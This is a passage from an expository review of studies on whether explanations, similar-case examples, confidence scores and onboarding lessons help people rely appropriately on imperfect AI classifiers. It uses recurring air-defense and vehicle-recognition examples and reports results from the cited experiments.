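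The rule also leaves out the other 9,700 tracks, some of which the network may label "missile" for different reasons. Covering every track would take at least 34 rules that each cover 3%, and more if they overlapped. Someone would then have to count the network's errors under each rule before an instructor could print a list of the conditions under which it errs. By contrast, the classifier follows the invented five-condition missile rule, so engineers can work out from that rule which jets it will mislabel.

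A fitted rule can also identify the wrong feature. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) warns that rules that approximate a model may use different features from the model and lead to incorrect conclusions. If nearly all fast tracks in the data also descend steeply, a rule about speed may match the output of a network that responds to descent. The rule will then fail to match the network on a fast jet in level flight.

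Users in *EUCA* (2021), a study of how laypeople see different explanations, found that adding conditions to a rule quickly made it less simple, but that a short rule could be too general. One participant said of a rule for identifying a bird that "it could apply to so many other birds."

### Rules and examples compared

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches most directly, in *Evaluating XAI*. They asked Dutch adults without diabetes to imagine that they had it and to decide before a meal whether to take more or less insulin than usual. A fictitious system gave advice based on factors such as exercise, sleep and temperature. One group saw a rule with the limit at which the advice would change. A second group saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and a similar one in which different advice had proved correct. A third group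 saw no explanation.

The first experiment tested how well 45 people understood the system. After 18 practice situations, they predicted its advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were better at naming the factor than either of the other groups. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved the predictions. Rules also made people feel that they understood the system better, but this feeling had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007).

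The second experiment tested the decisions of 45 other people. The system used some wrong limits and was right two-thirds of the time. During practice, participants learned whether each decision had been correct. People followed the advice more often with either kind of explanation than with none, even when the advice was wrong. Neither kind significantly improved the share of correct decisions.

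The system's thresholds suggest why the rules didn't help more. The correct dose was higher above 26°C, but the system raised its recommended dose only above 31°C. A person who knew both thresholds could override the advice at 28°C. The explanation gave only the system's threshold, so participants had to work out the correct one from feedback. An air defense operator who reads a learned classifier's rule has the same problem, with much less feedback.

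Each group had only about 15 people, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. But the system followed a few fixed rules and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, which should have made learning easier than it would be with a neural network. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) used real datasets and likewise found that AI predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations helped further.

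### Neighbors and heat maps with photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared neighbors with saliency maps directly. They showed 320 online participants photographs with a network's label and confidence score and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map or the three nearest training photographs from the class the network had chosen. One heat map came from a program that finds eye-catching objects and knows nothing about the network. These are the average shares of correct judgments:

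| Added to the label and confidence score | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (another saliency map) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of eye-catching objects | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbors | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Neighbors did best with everyday objects and nearly worst with dogs. For example, when the network labeled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the neighbors showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that anybody could see the bee-eater lacked. But when the network confused two similar breeds of dog, the neighbors showed dogs that laypeople could hardly tell from the one in the photograph.

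About two-thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, because the network had misclassified a third of the photographs and the researchers had slightly altered another third to fool it. When the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs, people shown neighbors judged 82.9% of the dogs correctly, more than with any other display. People shown only the confidence score, or heat maps, did worse than the 81.1% scored by a program that accepted labels above a confidence cutoff.

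The two results for dogs are compatible if neighbors mainly make people accept more labels, which helps when most labels are right and hurts when most are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that people shown explanations generally accepted more labels. But with everyday objects, neighbors raised accuracy by about four points over the confidence score alone on both ordinary and altered photographs, so they seem to have helped people tell right labels from wrong ones there. Heat maps raised accuracy by two to four points on the ordinary photographs, so the advantage of neighbors over maps was small.

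The researchers repeated the test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw neighbors were right 77% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68% of the time, but the groups are too small to show much about experts. The participants were also experts in neural networks, not in the objects they had to recognize.

When a neighbor is shown as a whole photograph, users can't tell which part of it made the network treat it as similar. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) introduces classifiers that mark the matching parts. The classifiers start with the 50 training photographs nearest the new one, divide each image into 49 patches, and find the five best-matching pairs of patches between the new photograph and each of the 50. They reorder the 50 photographs by these matches and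 choose the most common label among the top 20. Users see up to five photographs from the chosen class, with boxes around the matching patches.

About 60 laypeople used each display, and half of the labels they judged were wrong. The last row shows the version of the matching method that worked best for birds.

| Display | Correct judgments, everyday objects | Correct judgments, birds | Wrong bird labels rejected |
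|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% | 41% |
| Nearest neighbors | 75.8% | 64.8% | 33% |
| Neighbors with matched patches | 77.2% | 69.7% | 53% |

Plain neighbors made people worse at rejecting wrong bird labels, and matched patches made them better. With everyday objects, people did best without any explanation, which contradicts the 2021 result. The comparison is imperfect because each group used a different classifier and saw different photographs. In a fairer test that kept the same classifier, hiding the boxes lowered accuracy on birds from 69.7% to 65.7% but made no significant difference with everyday objects.

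The matched patches also made people more suspicious of right labels. People who saw them accepted 86% of the right bird labels, compared with 90% for people without explanations. Suppose an aid is right on 85 of 100 birds, which is close to the accuracy of these classifiers. People with matched patches would then judge about 81 labels correctly, and people without explanations about 83. But under the earlier payoffs, with one point gained for accepting a right label and four lost for accepting a wrong one, people with matched patches would score 45 and people without explanations 41. The patches are worth having only if accepting a wrong label does enough harm.

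### Neighbors that can disagree

In both studies, the display showed only neighbors from the class the network had proposed. For the truck on gravel, such a display would show two launchers and omit the two nearest photographs, which are trucks.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) tested a display that can reveal disagreement. Their 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 or guessed a person's profession from a biography, so the cases were tables and texts, not images. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with a model's advice. For half of the cases, they saw how much each feature had contributed to the advice. For the other half, they saw the two most similar training cases, with the model's answer and the true answer for each.

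When shown neighbors, participants were right 71% of the time in both tasks, up from about 60% alone. The advice was right in 62.5% of the cases. With feature explanations, they were right 61% of the time for incomes and 64% for biographies. When the advice was wrong, these explanations made them less accurate than they had been alone. Copying the nearest neighbor's true answer would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time, so participants must have used the neighbors in some other way.

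The counts that Chen and colleagues report suggest how. The following table adds them up for both tasks and shows how often participants ended with the right answer:

| Neighbors the model had classified correctly | Right answers when the advice was right | Right answers when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 87 of 93 | 9 of 33 |
| One | 27 of 37 | 5 of 22 |
| Neither | No cases | 20 of 23 |

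When the model had been wrong about both neighbors, its new advice was always wrong too, and participants nearly always avoided the error. When it had been right about both, its earlier success made them overconfident, and they caught few of its new errors. The neighbors seem to have worked mainly as a record of the model's performance on similar cases, which is close to the conditional reliability that an operator needs to know.

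Participants' comments point to another advantage of neighbors. People who saw them could form an impression of the case first, and they sometimes learned something from the neighbors, such as that a mention of a book club can indicate a teacher. Participants given feature explanations often argued with the weight of some feature or read only the highlighted words, and one said that the highlights made them "think less".

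Most of these participants had experience with machine learning, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory because the sample is small. The method may also need changes for neural networks. A large network can classify almost all of its training cases correctly, and its record on them would then always look good. Developers would have to take the neighbors from labeled cases they had kept out of training.

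### When the neighbors contradict right advice

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied explanations that don't fit the advice. They recruited 136 people, many with some knowledge of birds, and used a test to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant identified 12 birds, first alone and then with advice from a network, which was wrong about six of the birds. About half of the participants saw the three most similar training photographs, from any species and without names. The others saw a written description of the bird.

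The researchers called a set of three photographs correct if all three showed the species the network had proposed, and incorrect if at least two showed other species. In one incorrect set, the network had correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. Incorrect sets made people who had been wrong at first less likely to switch to the network's right answer. The share who switched was 26 percentage points lower for non-experts and 16 points lower for experts, though the difference for experts could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

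When the advice was wrong, "incorrect" neighbors helped experts keep the right answer. Experts who had identified the bird correctly on their own kept their answer 57% of the time when the neighbors didn't fit the advice, but only 29% of the time when they did. This is probably because three photographs of the wrong species look like support for the wrong answer. In one case, the network classified a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, and the explanation counted as incorrect even though all three neighbors showed the right species.

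People thus treated agreement among the neighbors as evidence for the advice. In this experiment it wasn't evidence, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of fitting and unfitting explanations for right and wrong advice. With a real network, unfitting neighbors are probably more common when the advice is wrong, so the experts' habit would help them. How much it would help depends on how often the neighbors disagree with right labels and with wrong ones, which Morrison and colleagues don't report.

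Written descriptions had much less effect on reliance, whether or not they were accurate. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, reanalyzed the data from the same 136 people, so their results are not independent confirmation. They found that the effect of an explanation may also depend on whether a person prefers to think in words or pictures. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a later experiment in which people classified architectural styles with written explanations. Incorrect explanations worsened both their decisions and their later performance when they did the task alone. An operator who learns to recognize vehicles from an aid's faulty explanations might therefore keep making mistakes after the aid is gone.

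### Whether examples are better than maps

Examples are more likely than saliency maps to support calibrated reliance, depending on what the display includes. From neighbors in every class, shown with their true labels and distances, an operator can learn that a case is unfamiliar or that the network has failed on similar ones, which a saliency map doesn't show. If the display includes only neighbors from the proposed class, the operator sees mostly support for that label. In the 2022 bird test, people accepted more wrong labels with this kind of display than with no explanation.

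Other comparisons are less favorable to examples. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature explanations at promoting appropriate reliance. In the experiment with 220 physicians, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis was not clearly better than a highlighted region at helping them reject wrong advice. The tasks and types of example differ so much that no single ranking is likely to hold. Examples seem most useful when the operator can quickly see a relevant difference.

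Similar-case explanations also assume that the operator judges similarity roughly as the network does. Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 study includes a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, that a nearest-neighbor classifier labeled "parachute" because the ibex and the parachutes all appeared against a blue sky with clouds. An operator would reject that label at once. The mismatch is more dangerous when the neighbors look relevant but the network matched them on an irrelevant feature. If the launcher aid matches a distant truck to launchers because of the sand, an operator who can't make out whether the truck has a tube may see three similar vehicles and accept the label.

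*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) points out that examples make sense only if people can understand the cases shown. A radar track is fairly easy to understand because a program can list its speed, altitude and descent beside those of similar tracks, much as Chen and colleagues did with incomes. A radar image of a vehicle is harder because the vehicle appears as a group of bright points, and an operator who can't recognize it in one image may not recognize it in four.

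Military training data may also be too secret to show. An image can reveal what a sensor can detect or which foreign equipment someone has photographed. A display could instead give only counts, such as that the aid labeled 12 of the 20 most similar past tracks "missile" and that nine of those 12 were friendly jets. The operator could not compare the cases directly but would still see how often the aid had been wrong about them. Since real missiles are rare, many of the past tracks would have to come from tests or simulations, and the record would be useful only to the extent that these resemble real tracks.

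## Confidence scores shown with each classification

A record of similar past cases gives the operator a rough idea of how often the aid is right about tracks like the current one. A confidence score shows the aid's own estimate of the probability that each label is right. If the scores are accurate, the operator needs only a threshold for accepting labels, not a list of the conditions under which the aid errs. With the usual payoffs (one point gained for accepting a correct label, four lost for accepting a wrong one), the rule is to accept labels that score above 80% and check the rest.

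Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the aid is right. For example, 80% of the labels with a score of 80% should be correct.

Confidence scores can be calibrated and still not be useful. The earlier aid is right on 96% of ordinary tracks and 36% of steep descents, or 90% overall. If it showed those two rates as its confidence for each kind of track, an operator who knew nothing about steep descents would still check the ten steep descents and score 72. If it showed 90% beside every label, its confidence would also be calibrated, but the operator would accept every label and score 50.

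### Pilots in icing conditions

The most encouraging experiment is reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). It tested a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect and handle icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its current confidence.

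*The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) describes the study more fully. The aid was 70% reliable overall, and its updated confidence varied between 89%, 50% and 25%. Pilots who knew only the overall figure tended to follow the aid's advice too often. Those given updated confidence followed it more appropriately, had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

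Pilots with updated confidence were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. This probably accounts for some of the benefit, but reversing a response would be hard in air defense. A pilot who responds wrongly can feel the aircraft getting worse and try something else, while a crew that has launched an interceptor has little chance to recall it. The three confidence levels were also far apart, so a change was easy to notice.

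A later dissertation, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), was less encouraging. It compared several ways of displaying an aid's confidence with not displaying it, and found no difference in trust or performance. Price doubted whether participants had used the scores at all.

### When reliance changes but accuracy doesn't

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers predicted people's incomes with a model's help. Workers who saw confidence scores relied on the model more when the score was above 80%, as they should have. But their final predictions were no more accurate than those of workers without scores.

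The likely reason is that the same cases tended to be hard for both people and the model. Like the earlier warnings about when an aid is weak, a low score improves the result only if the person can do better than the model on those cases or can check them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations that showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction. These did not help people adjust their trust, but only nine additional participants saw them, too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers also point out that confidence scores do little to help people build a mental model of the aid. After following the scores for a month, someone may know no more about when the aid errs than on the first day.

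### What people take a low score to mean

An experiment with simulated radar images shows how people can misread even a perfectly calibrated score. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had 41 students look for a hidden military target in images shown for one second each. An aid then reported 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present, and these figures matched the actual frequency of targets. On some trials there was no aid. The table shows the results for poor-quality images, with 24 images at each level.

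| Aid's confidence that a target was present | Images without a target | Share of these that students reported as targets | False alarms per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 | 81% | 4.9 |
| 50% | 12 | 58% | 7.0 |
| 25% | 18 | 41% | 7.4 |
| No aid | 12 | 57% | 6.8 |

Spain and Bliss see the high rate of false alarms at 75% as a drawback of showing confidence, similar to overreliance, but the rate is misleading because few of those images lacked a target. In absolute numbers, students raised fewer false alarms at 75% than without the aid. Anyone who uses a score well will report doubtful shapes as targets more often when targets are common.

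The students did worse at 25%. Somebody who always answered "no target" would have been right on 18 of the 24 images, but the averages imply that the students were right on only about 13. They reported a target on nine or ten of these images, although only six contained one.

Spain's dissertation, which used a similar task with 115 participants, also found inappropriate trust at low confidence. A score of 25% means that a target is probably absent, so it is as informative as a score of 75%. The dissertation's explanation is that people took the score as a sign of how capable the aid was, in which case 25% would mean that the aid didn't know. A display that read "no target, 75%" might prevent this mistake, but neither experiment tested one.

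### Probabilities and written explanations

In April 2026, Cohen, Feng and colleagues compared probabilities with explanations written by language models in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave university students either ten visual puzzles, each asking for the missing panel of a pattern, or ten logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten and wrong on four. Twenty students saw each display.

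| | Puzzles, probabilities | Puzzles, explanations | Logic, probabilities | Logic, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 75.8% | 84.2% | 55.0% | 89.2% |
| Corrected wrong advice | 37.5% | 16.2% | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Final answers correct | 60.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, students corrected more than twice as many wrong answers when they saw probabilities, but the differences among the four displays tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The probabilities and the explanations also came from different models, so the two groups did not necessarily see the same wrong answers. A correction counted only if the student found the right answer, and students without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles.

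Cohen and colleagues also tested what would have happened if a simple rule, rather than the students, had decided when to accept the AI's answer. The rule accepts the AI's answer if its probability is far enough ahead of the second most likely answer, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. It would have been right on 69.5% of the puzzles, nine percentage points more than the students who saw the same probabilities. It would have corrected fewer of the AI's wrong answers than the students did (31.2% compared with 37.5%), but this is outweighed by how many more of the right ones it would have followed (95% compared with 75.8%). This analysis was done afterward on the same students' answers, so the rule still needs a fresh test, but the result suggests that people don't apply a threshold consistently even when a good one exists.

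On the logic questions, people who saw the AI's probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer, who got 48.5% right. The model often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities, so no threshold could have separated them well from the correct ones. People did much better with explanations, perhaps because a reader can check a written argument step by step.

### Calibrating the scores

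Engineers can often calibrate a network's scores after training by comparing them with its actual results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this changes people's decisions. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 workers decided whether to approve loans. The workers' decisions followed calibrated predictions about as closely as uncalibrated ones.

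This is less surprising given that the uncalibrated scores were off by only about nine percentage points on average for rain and six for loans, so there was little to correct. A network that was right only half the time when it showed a score of 95% would be a harder test.

The researchers then adjusted the calibrated scores for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The adjustment exaggerates the scores to compensate. Under the researchers' formula, an 80% chance appears as about 94%. In both experiments, participants' decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone, but their ratings of trust did not change.

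Such an adjustment would be dangerous for an operator who has learned a threshold. By the same formula, a label that is right 66% of the time would appear with a score of 80%, and an operator who accepted it would lose 0.7 points on average. The adjustment may suit people who react to a general impression of the number, but an operator who compares the number with a threshold needs the true one. Following predictions closely also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because it includes following the wrong predictions.

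### Lower scores on wrong answers

The example of the aid that always shows 90% suggests a different test, varying how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, as Li and Steyvers (2025) did in *Beyond Accuracy*. They asked 110 online participants which of four colors was most common in a three-second animation of dots. In each of 100 trials, participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their answer, and then learned the correct one.

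Separation in the table is the same measure as in the hospital tests of saliency maps. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means they do so perfectly. The last column, calculated from the researchers' formula, gives the accuracy of a person who has a 55% chance of being right on each trial (about the participants' average) and who switches to the AI's answer whenever the AI is more likely to be right.

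| AI's accuracy | Separation | Participants' final accuracy | Ideal use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 77% |

Participants came within four points of this ideal in every group, and the AI in the last row helped them more than three of the four more accurate AIs did. So people can use scores well if the scores are informative and users get enough feedback to learn what they mean. An air defense crew rarely gets this feedback outside a simulator.

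Separation is also harder to improve than calibration. If a score is always ten points too high, engineers can calibrate it by subtracting ten points. But if right and wrong answers have the same scores, rescaling the scores won't separate them.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied scores for people who can't see the AI's input. Participants judged whether a vision-language model (a language model that can process images) had correctly answered a question about a photograph. They read the question, the answer and the model's written explanation, but didn't see the photograph. A radar crew similarly sees measurements and a label, but not the aircraft.

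Some participants also saw a score for the quality of the explanation. The best score was based on both how many of the explanation's visual details a second model could confirm in the photograph and how well the explanation ruled out other answers. On one set of questions, this score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced overreliance by 15.4 points, compared with the explanation alone. The real scores also helped more than random numbers shown the same way, so the benefit did not come merely from showing a number. These figures exclude cases in which participants said they were unsure.

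He and colleagues then showed users four kinds of score under the same description. The scores' calibration error explained about 60% of the variation in user accuracy. Nizri and colleagues rescaled one network's predictions, while He and colleagues compared scores based on different evidence, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The scores He and colleagues compared also differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. With only four kinds of score, the study can't show whether calibration or this separation mattered.

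### Scores outside the training data

A confidence score helps only where it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. That condition can fail for the launcher aid, which labels a vehicle "launcher" if T + S is more than 0.75. Suppose its confidence rises with the distance above that limit. The truck on sand has a sum of 1.1 and the launcher on a road has 0.9, so the wrong label gets the higher score, and any confidence threshold that rejects the truck also rejects the launcher.

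Testing at the range would not have revealed this problem, because the aid classified every vehicle there correctly and its scores could have been perfectly calibrated on those photographs.

Scores can also become inaccurate when the proportions of objects change, even if each type of object looks the same as before. Suppose a network's "missile" labels with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time in tests with equal numbers of missiles and friendly jets. In a sector with one missile for every 100 jets, the odds that such a label is right fall from 9:1 to 9:100, or about 8%. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new proportions, but in a war they may have to guess them.

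The failure is sometimes only partial. In the hospital tests described earlier, the network's margin still distinguished right flags from wrong ones at the new sites better than chance, but only moderately well. An operator can't tell from the display whether the scores still work, because a score of 90% looks the same even when labels with that score are right only 8% of the time. The crew could find out by checking a sample of the high-scoring labels, but those labels are above the threshold, so the crew is supposed to accept them without checking.

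## Teaching operators where a neural classifier fails

Engineers can audit an aid's labels before a battle, which a crew can't do during one. The engineers can run the network on cases whose true class they know, find groups of cases in which operators rely on it too much or too little, and describe those groups on a card. The card is something like the list of conditions for a rule-based aid, although the engineers make it by counting errors instead of reading rules.

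### Finding groups of cases

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, proposed such a procedure for onboarding, which is instruction about an aid's strengths and weaknesses before a person starts to use it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, extended it. Both versions search for cases in which people's habits are wrong, and these are not always the cases in which the aid is weak. Suppose engineers test the launcher aid on 200 new photographs and record what untaught operators do with its labels:

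| Photographs | Number | Aid right | Operators right on their own | Operators' habit | Right with this habit | Right with the opposite habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, by day | 40 | 22 | 34 | Accept the label | 22 | 34 |
| Roads, by day | 100 | 92 | 90 | Accept the label | 92 | 90 |
| Night | 60 | 48 | 33 | Judge for themselves | 33 | 48 |

These habits produce 147 right answers, fewer than the aid alone (162) or the operators alone (157). If operators learn to judge for themselves on sand and accept the aid's label at night, they get 174 right. A list of the aid's weak spots would have misled them about night photographs, because the aid is less accurate at night than on roads by day but still more accurate at night than the operators.

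To find such groups in real data, the 2023 procedure needs the right answer to each case, the AI's answer, the answers people give without the AI, and a record of whether they use its answer when they have it. The AI must not have trained on these cases, or it will look too accurate. A program then turns each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same space, so that a photograph of a dark road lies close to the words "road at night". A region consists of all cases for which

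‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ

Here e combines the case's numbers with the AI's answer, c is the center of the region, w stretches or shrinks each dimension, and γ is the radius. Because e includes the answer, a region can cover only the "launcher" labels on sand, for example. The program adjusts c, w and γ to make the region's gain as large as possible:

G = Σ (loss under the present habit − loss under the new advice)

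If each error counts as a loss of 1, the advice for sand in the example gains 18 − 6 = 12, and the advice for night gains 27 − 12 = 15. A region must also be neither very small nor very large, and most cases in it must call for the same action. In one test, Mozannar and colleagues required each region to contain between 1% and 20% of the cases, and at least 80% of the cases in a region to call for the same action.

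The program's regions can be good enough to act on even when they do not match the true pattern behind the errors. To test the match, the researchers simulated an AI and people with known strong and weak regions, then compared these with the regions the program found. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the program scored 0.02 for road photographs, 0.07 for everyday photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. In a separate simulation with real AI models, following ten of the program's regions led to slightly fewer errors on new road photographs than following regions from three other methods (17.8% against about 19%).

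### Putting a region into words

In the 2021 experiment, fifty online workers had to write their own rules for when a simulated AI was right or wrong. They answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to the AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. In each of nine lessons, a worker answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, looked at two contrasting examples and wrote down a rule. Only 25 of the 50 wrote accurate rules, even though the AI's errors depended entirely on the topic. Some of the other workers wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people". When the lessons used examples chosen by a different method, only 14 of another 50 workers wrote accurate rules.

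The taught workers scored 58.2 out of 100, and workers without lessons scored 57.6. The taught workers were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Among the taught workers, those who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5. Most of this difference came from the questions they answered themselves, so it may be that careful readers both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. On the questions they left to the AI, workers with accurate rules scored only 53.4. The AI would have scored about 47 on questions picked at random, and a worker who followed the rules strictly should have scored close to 100.

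In the 2023 version, a language model is given captions of 15 photographs from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a description that distinguishes the two groups. The program then finds the outside photograph that fits the description best and the inside photograph that fits it worst, adds their captions to the list, and prompts the model for a new description.

One region consisted of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways, night and weather but not the lack of traffic, because captions mention the cars in a picture, not their absence. The program then found a busy city street at night, and after two rounds the description referred to a "clear and uncongested highway during the night". In another test, the program described a set of photographs with apples as "fruit" without outside examples and as "apple" with them.

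Even a good description of a region may cover different cases from the region. Suppose an aid is right on 12 of the 40 photographs in a region, and the description also fits 40 other photographs, of which the aid gets 36 right. The operator is taught that the aid's accuracy is 30%, but uses the description to recognize cases, and the aid is right on 60% of the photographs that fit it.

### A task where lessons helped and one where they did not

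Mozannar and colleagues taught each region with an example. The participant answered it with the AI's help and learned whether their own answer and the AI's were right. They then saw a description of the region, advice to use or ignore the AI there, human and AI accuracy in the region, and more photographs. Participants repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Some participants saw the advice beside each case during the test, either in addition to the lessons or instead of them. The participants were online workers, and each group in the road-photograph experiment had 50 people.

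| | Traffic lights in blurred road photographs | Multiple-choice exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice beside each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons significantly raised accuracy on the road photographs, by 5.4 percentage points to 82.6%. Another group reached 80.4% after simpler lessons, which had no descriptions and used regions from a different method. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the regions or their descriptions accounted for the improvement. The researchers argue that practice alone can't explain the success of their lessons, because the simpler ones were not significantly better than no lessons, but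 that result doesn't show that the two kinds of lessons differ in effect.

Lessons had no effect on how well people did on the exam questions. People knew much less than the AI about these questions, so they had few chances to improve on its answers. The AI also gave a short explanation with each answer and often flagged answers as uncertain, so people already had a reason to doubt some of them. AI advice without lessons may even have made people do worse, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

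All participants, taught or not, had also read a card listing the AI's accuracy for various kinds of case. According to the card, the AI was right on 62% of road photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% of those with none. A person cannot tell which figure applies without already knowing whether the photograph contains traffic lights, which is the question the AI is meant to help answer. To use the figures, the person has to work out that the AI misses lights more often than it reports ones that are not there, so its "no" may deserve more doubt than its "yes", depending on how common lights are.

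### Descriptions shown beside the case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested descriptions of an AI's behavior without prior lessons. They asked 225 online workers to sort hotel reviews into real and fake, satellite images by what they showed, or birds by species. Some worked alone, some with a simulated AI, and some with the AI and descriptions. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one weak group and one of five in another. For these ten cases, workers given descriptions saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

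Workers who had the AI with descriptions did better than people without AI on the review and bird tasks. But they did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than workers who had the AI without descriptions, and this second comparison is the one that shows what descriptions add. The experiment had about 25 people in each condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

The descriptions helped most clearly with two woodpecker species that the AI often confused. Workers who had the AI but not the descriptions identified these birds less accurately than workers without the AI, and adding the descriptions removed this loss. Workers could tell the birds apart when they had a reason to check. With satellite images, workers were right about 90% of the time on their own and caught the AI's errors without a warning.

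The descriptions made no significant difference on the AI's weak groups, which were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that workers didn't know whether to override the AI. But a review is either real or fake, so an accuracy of 20% is as informative as one of 80%, just like the low confidence scores in the radar-image experiment. Workers could have reversed every label in that group without reading the reviews, but apparently they didn't realize this.

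The researchers set the AI's accuracy in each group themselves. With a real network, somebody has to discover the groups first. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) fitted decision trees to a system's errors. Such a tree groups cases by their recorded features and gives an error rate for each group. In the earlier example with 100 trucks, a tree could separate sand from roads, but it could find the texture feature that causes the errors only if somebody had recorded it.

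Users can also report failures in their own words. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) presents a tool for grouping hundreds or thousands of such reports and checking whether they point to a systematic error.

Developers who know that a classifier performs poorly on some group of inputs can't always fix it. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners described fixing one problem and causing unrelated failures, and the additional training data may be expensive or hard to find. In the meantime, a description of the group can help operators.

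### Warnings about limitations

A general warning takes less work than a list of weak groups. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared five kinds of onboarding with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Each person saw 15 cases. A case consisted of a photograph, a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a saliency map with an expert's outline of the lesion. All participants learned how to read this display. Beyond that, the groups saw different things:

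- no examples
- examples of confident predictions
- examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction a lot even though the lesion is the same

For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. They also filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the whole system. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's actual performance.

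Only the demonstration of limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. The difference from the group without examples was significant for only three of the six measures of performance for the trust ratings, and four for estimated accuracy. A similar difference in the questionnaire disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as how readily people trust AI in general.

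The warned participants trusted the predictions more than the group without examples did, with average ratings of 73 and 67 out of 100. Openness about its limitations may have made the system seem more honest. A general rise in trust can improve average calibration if people started out too distrustful, but it doesn't help them identify the wrong predictions. The study recorded only ratings, so it can't show whether people would have accepted correct predictions and rejected wrong ones.

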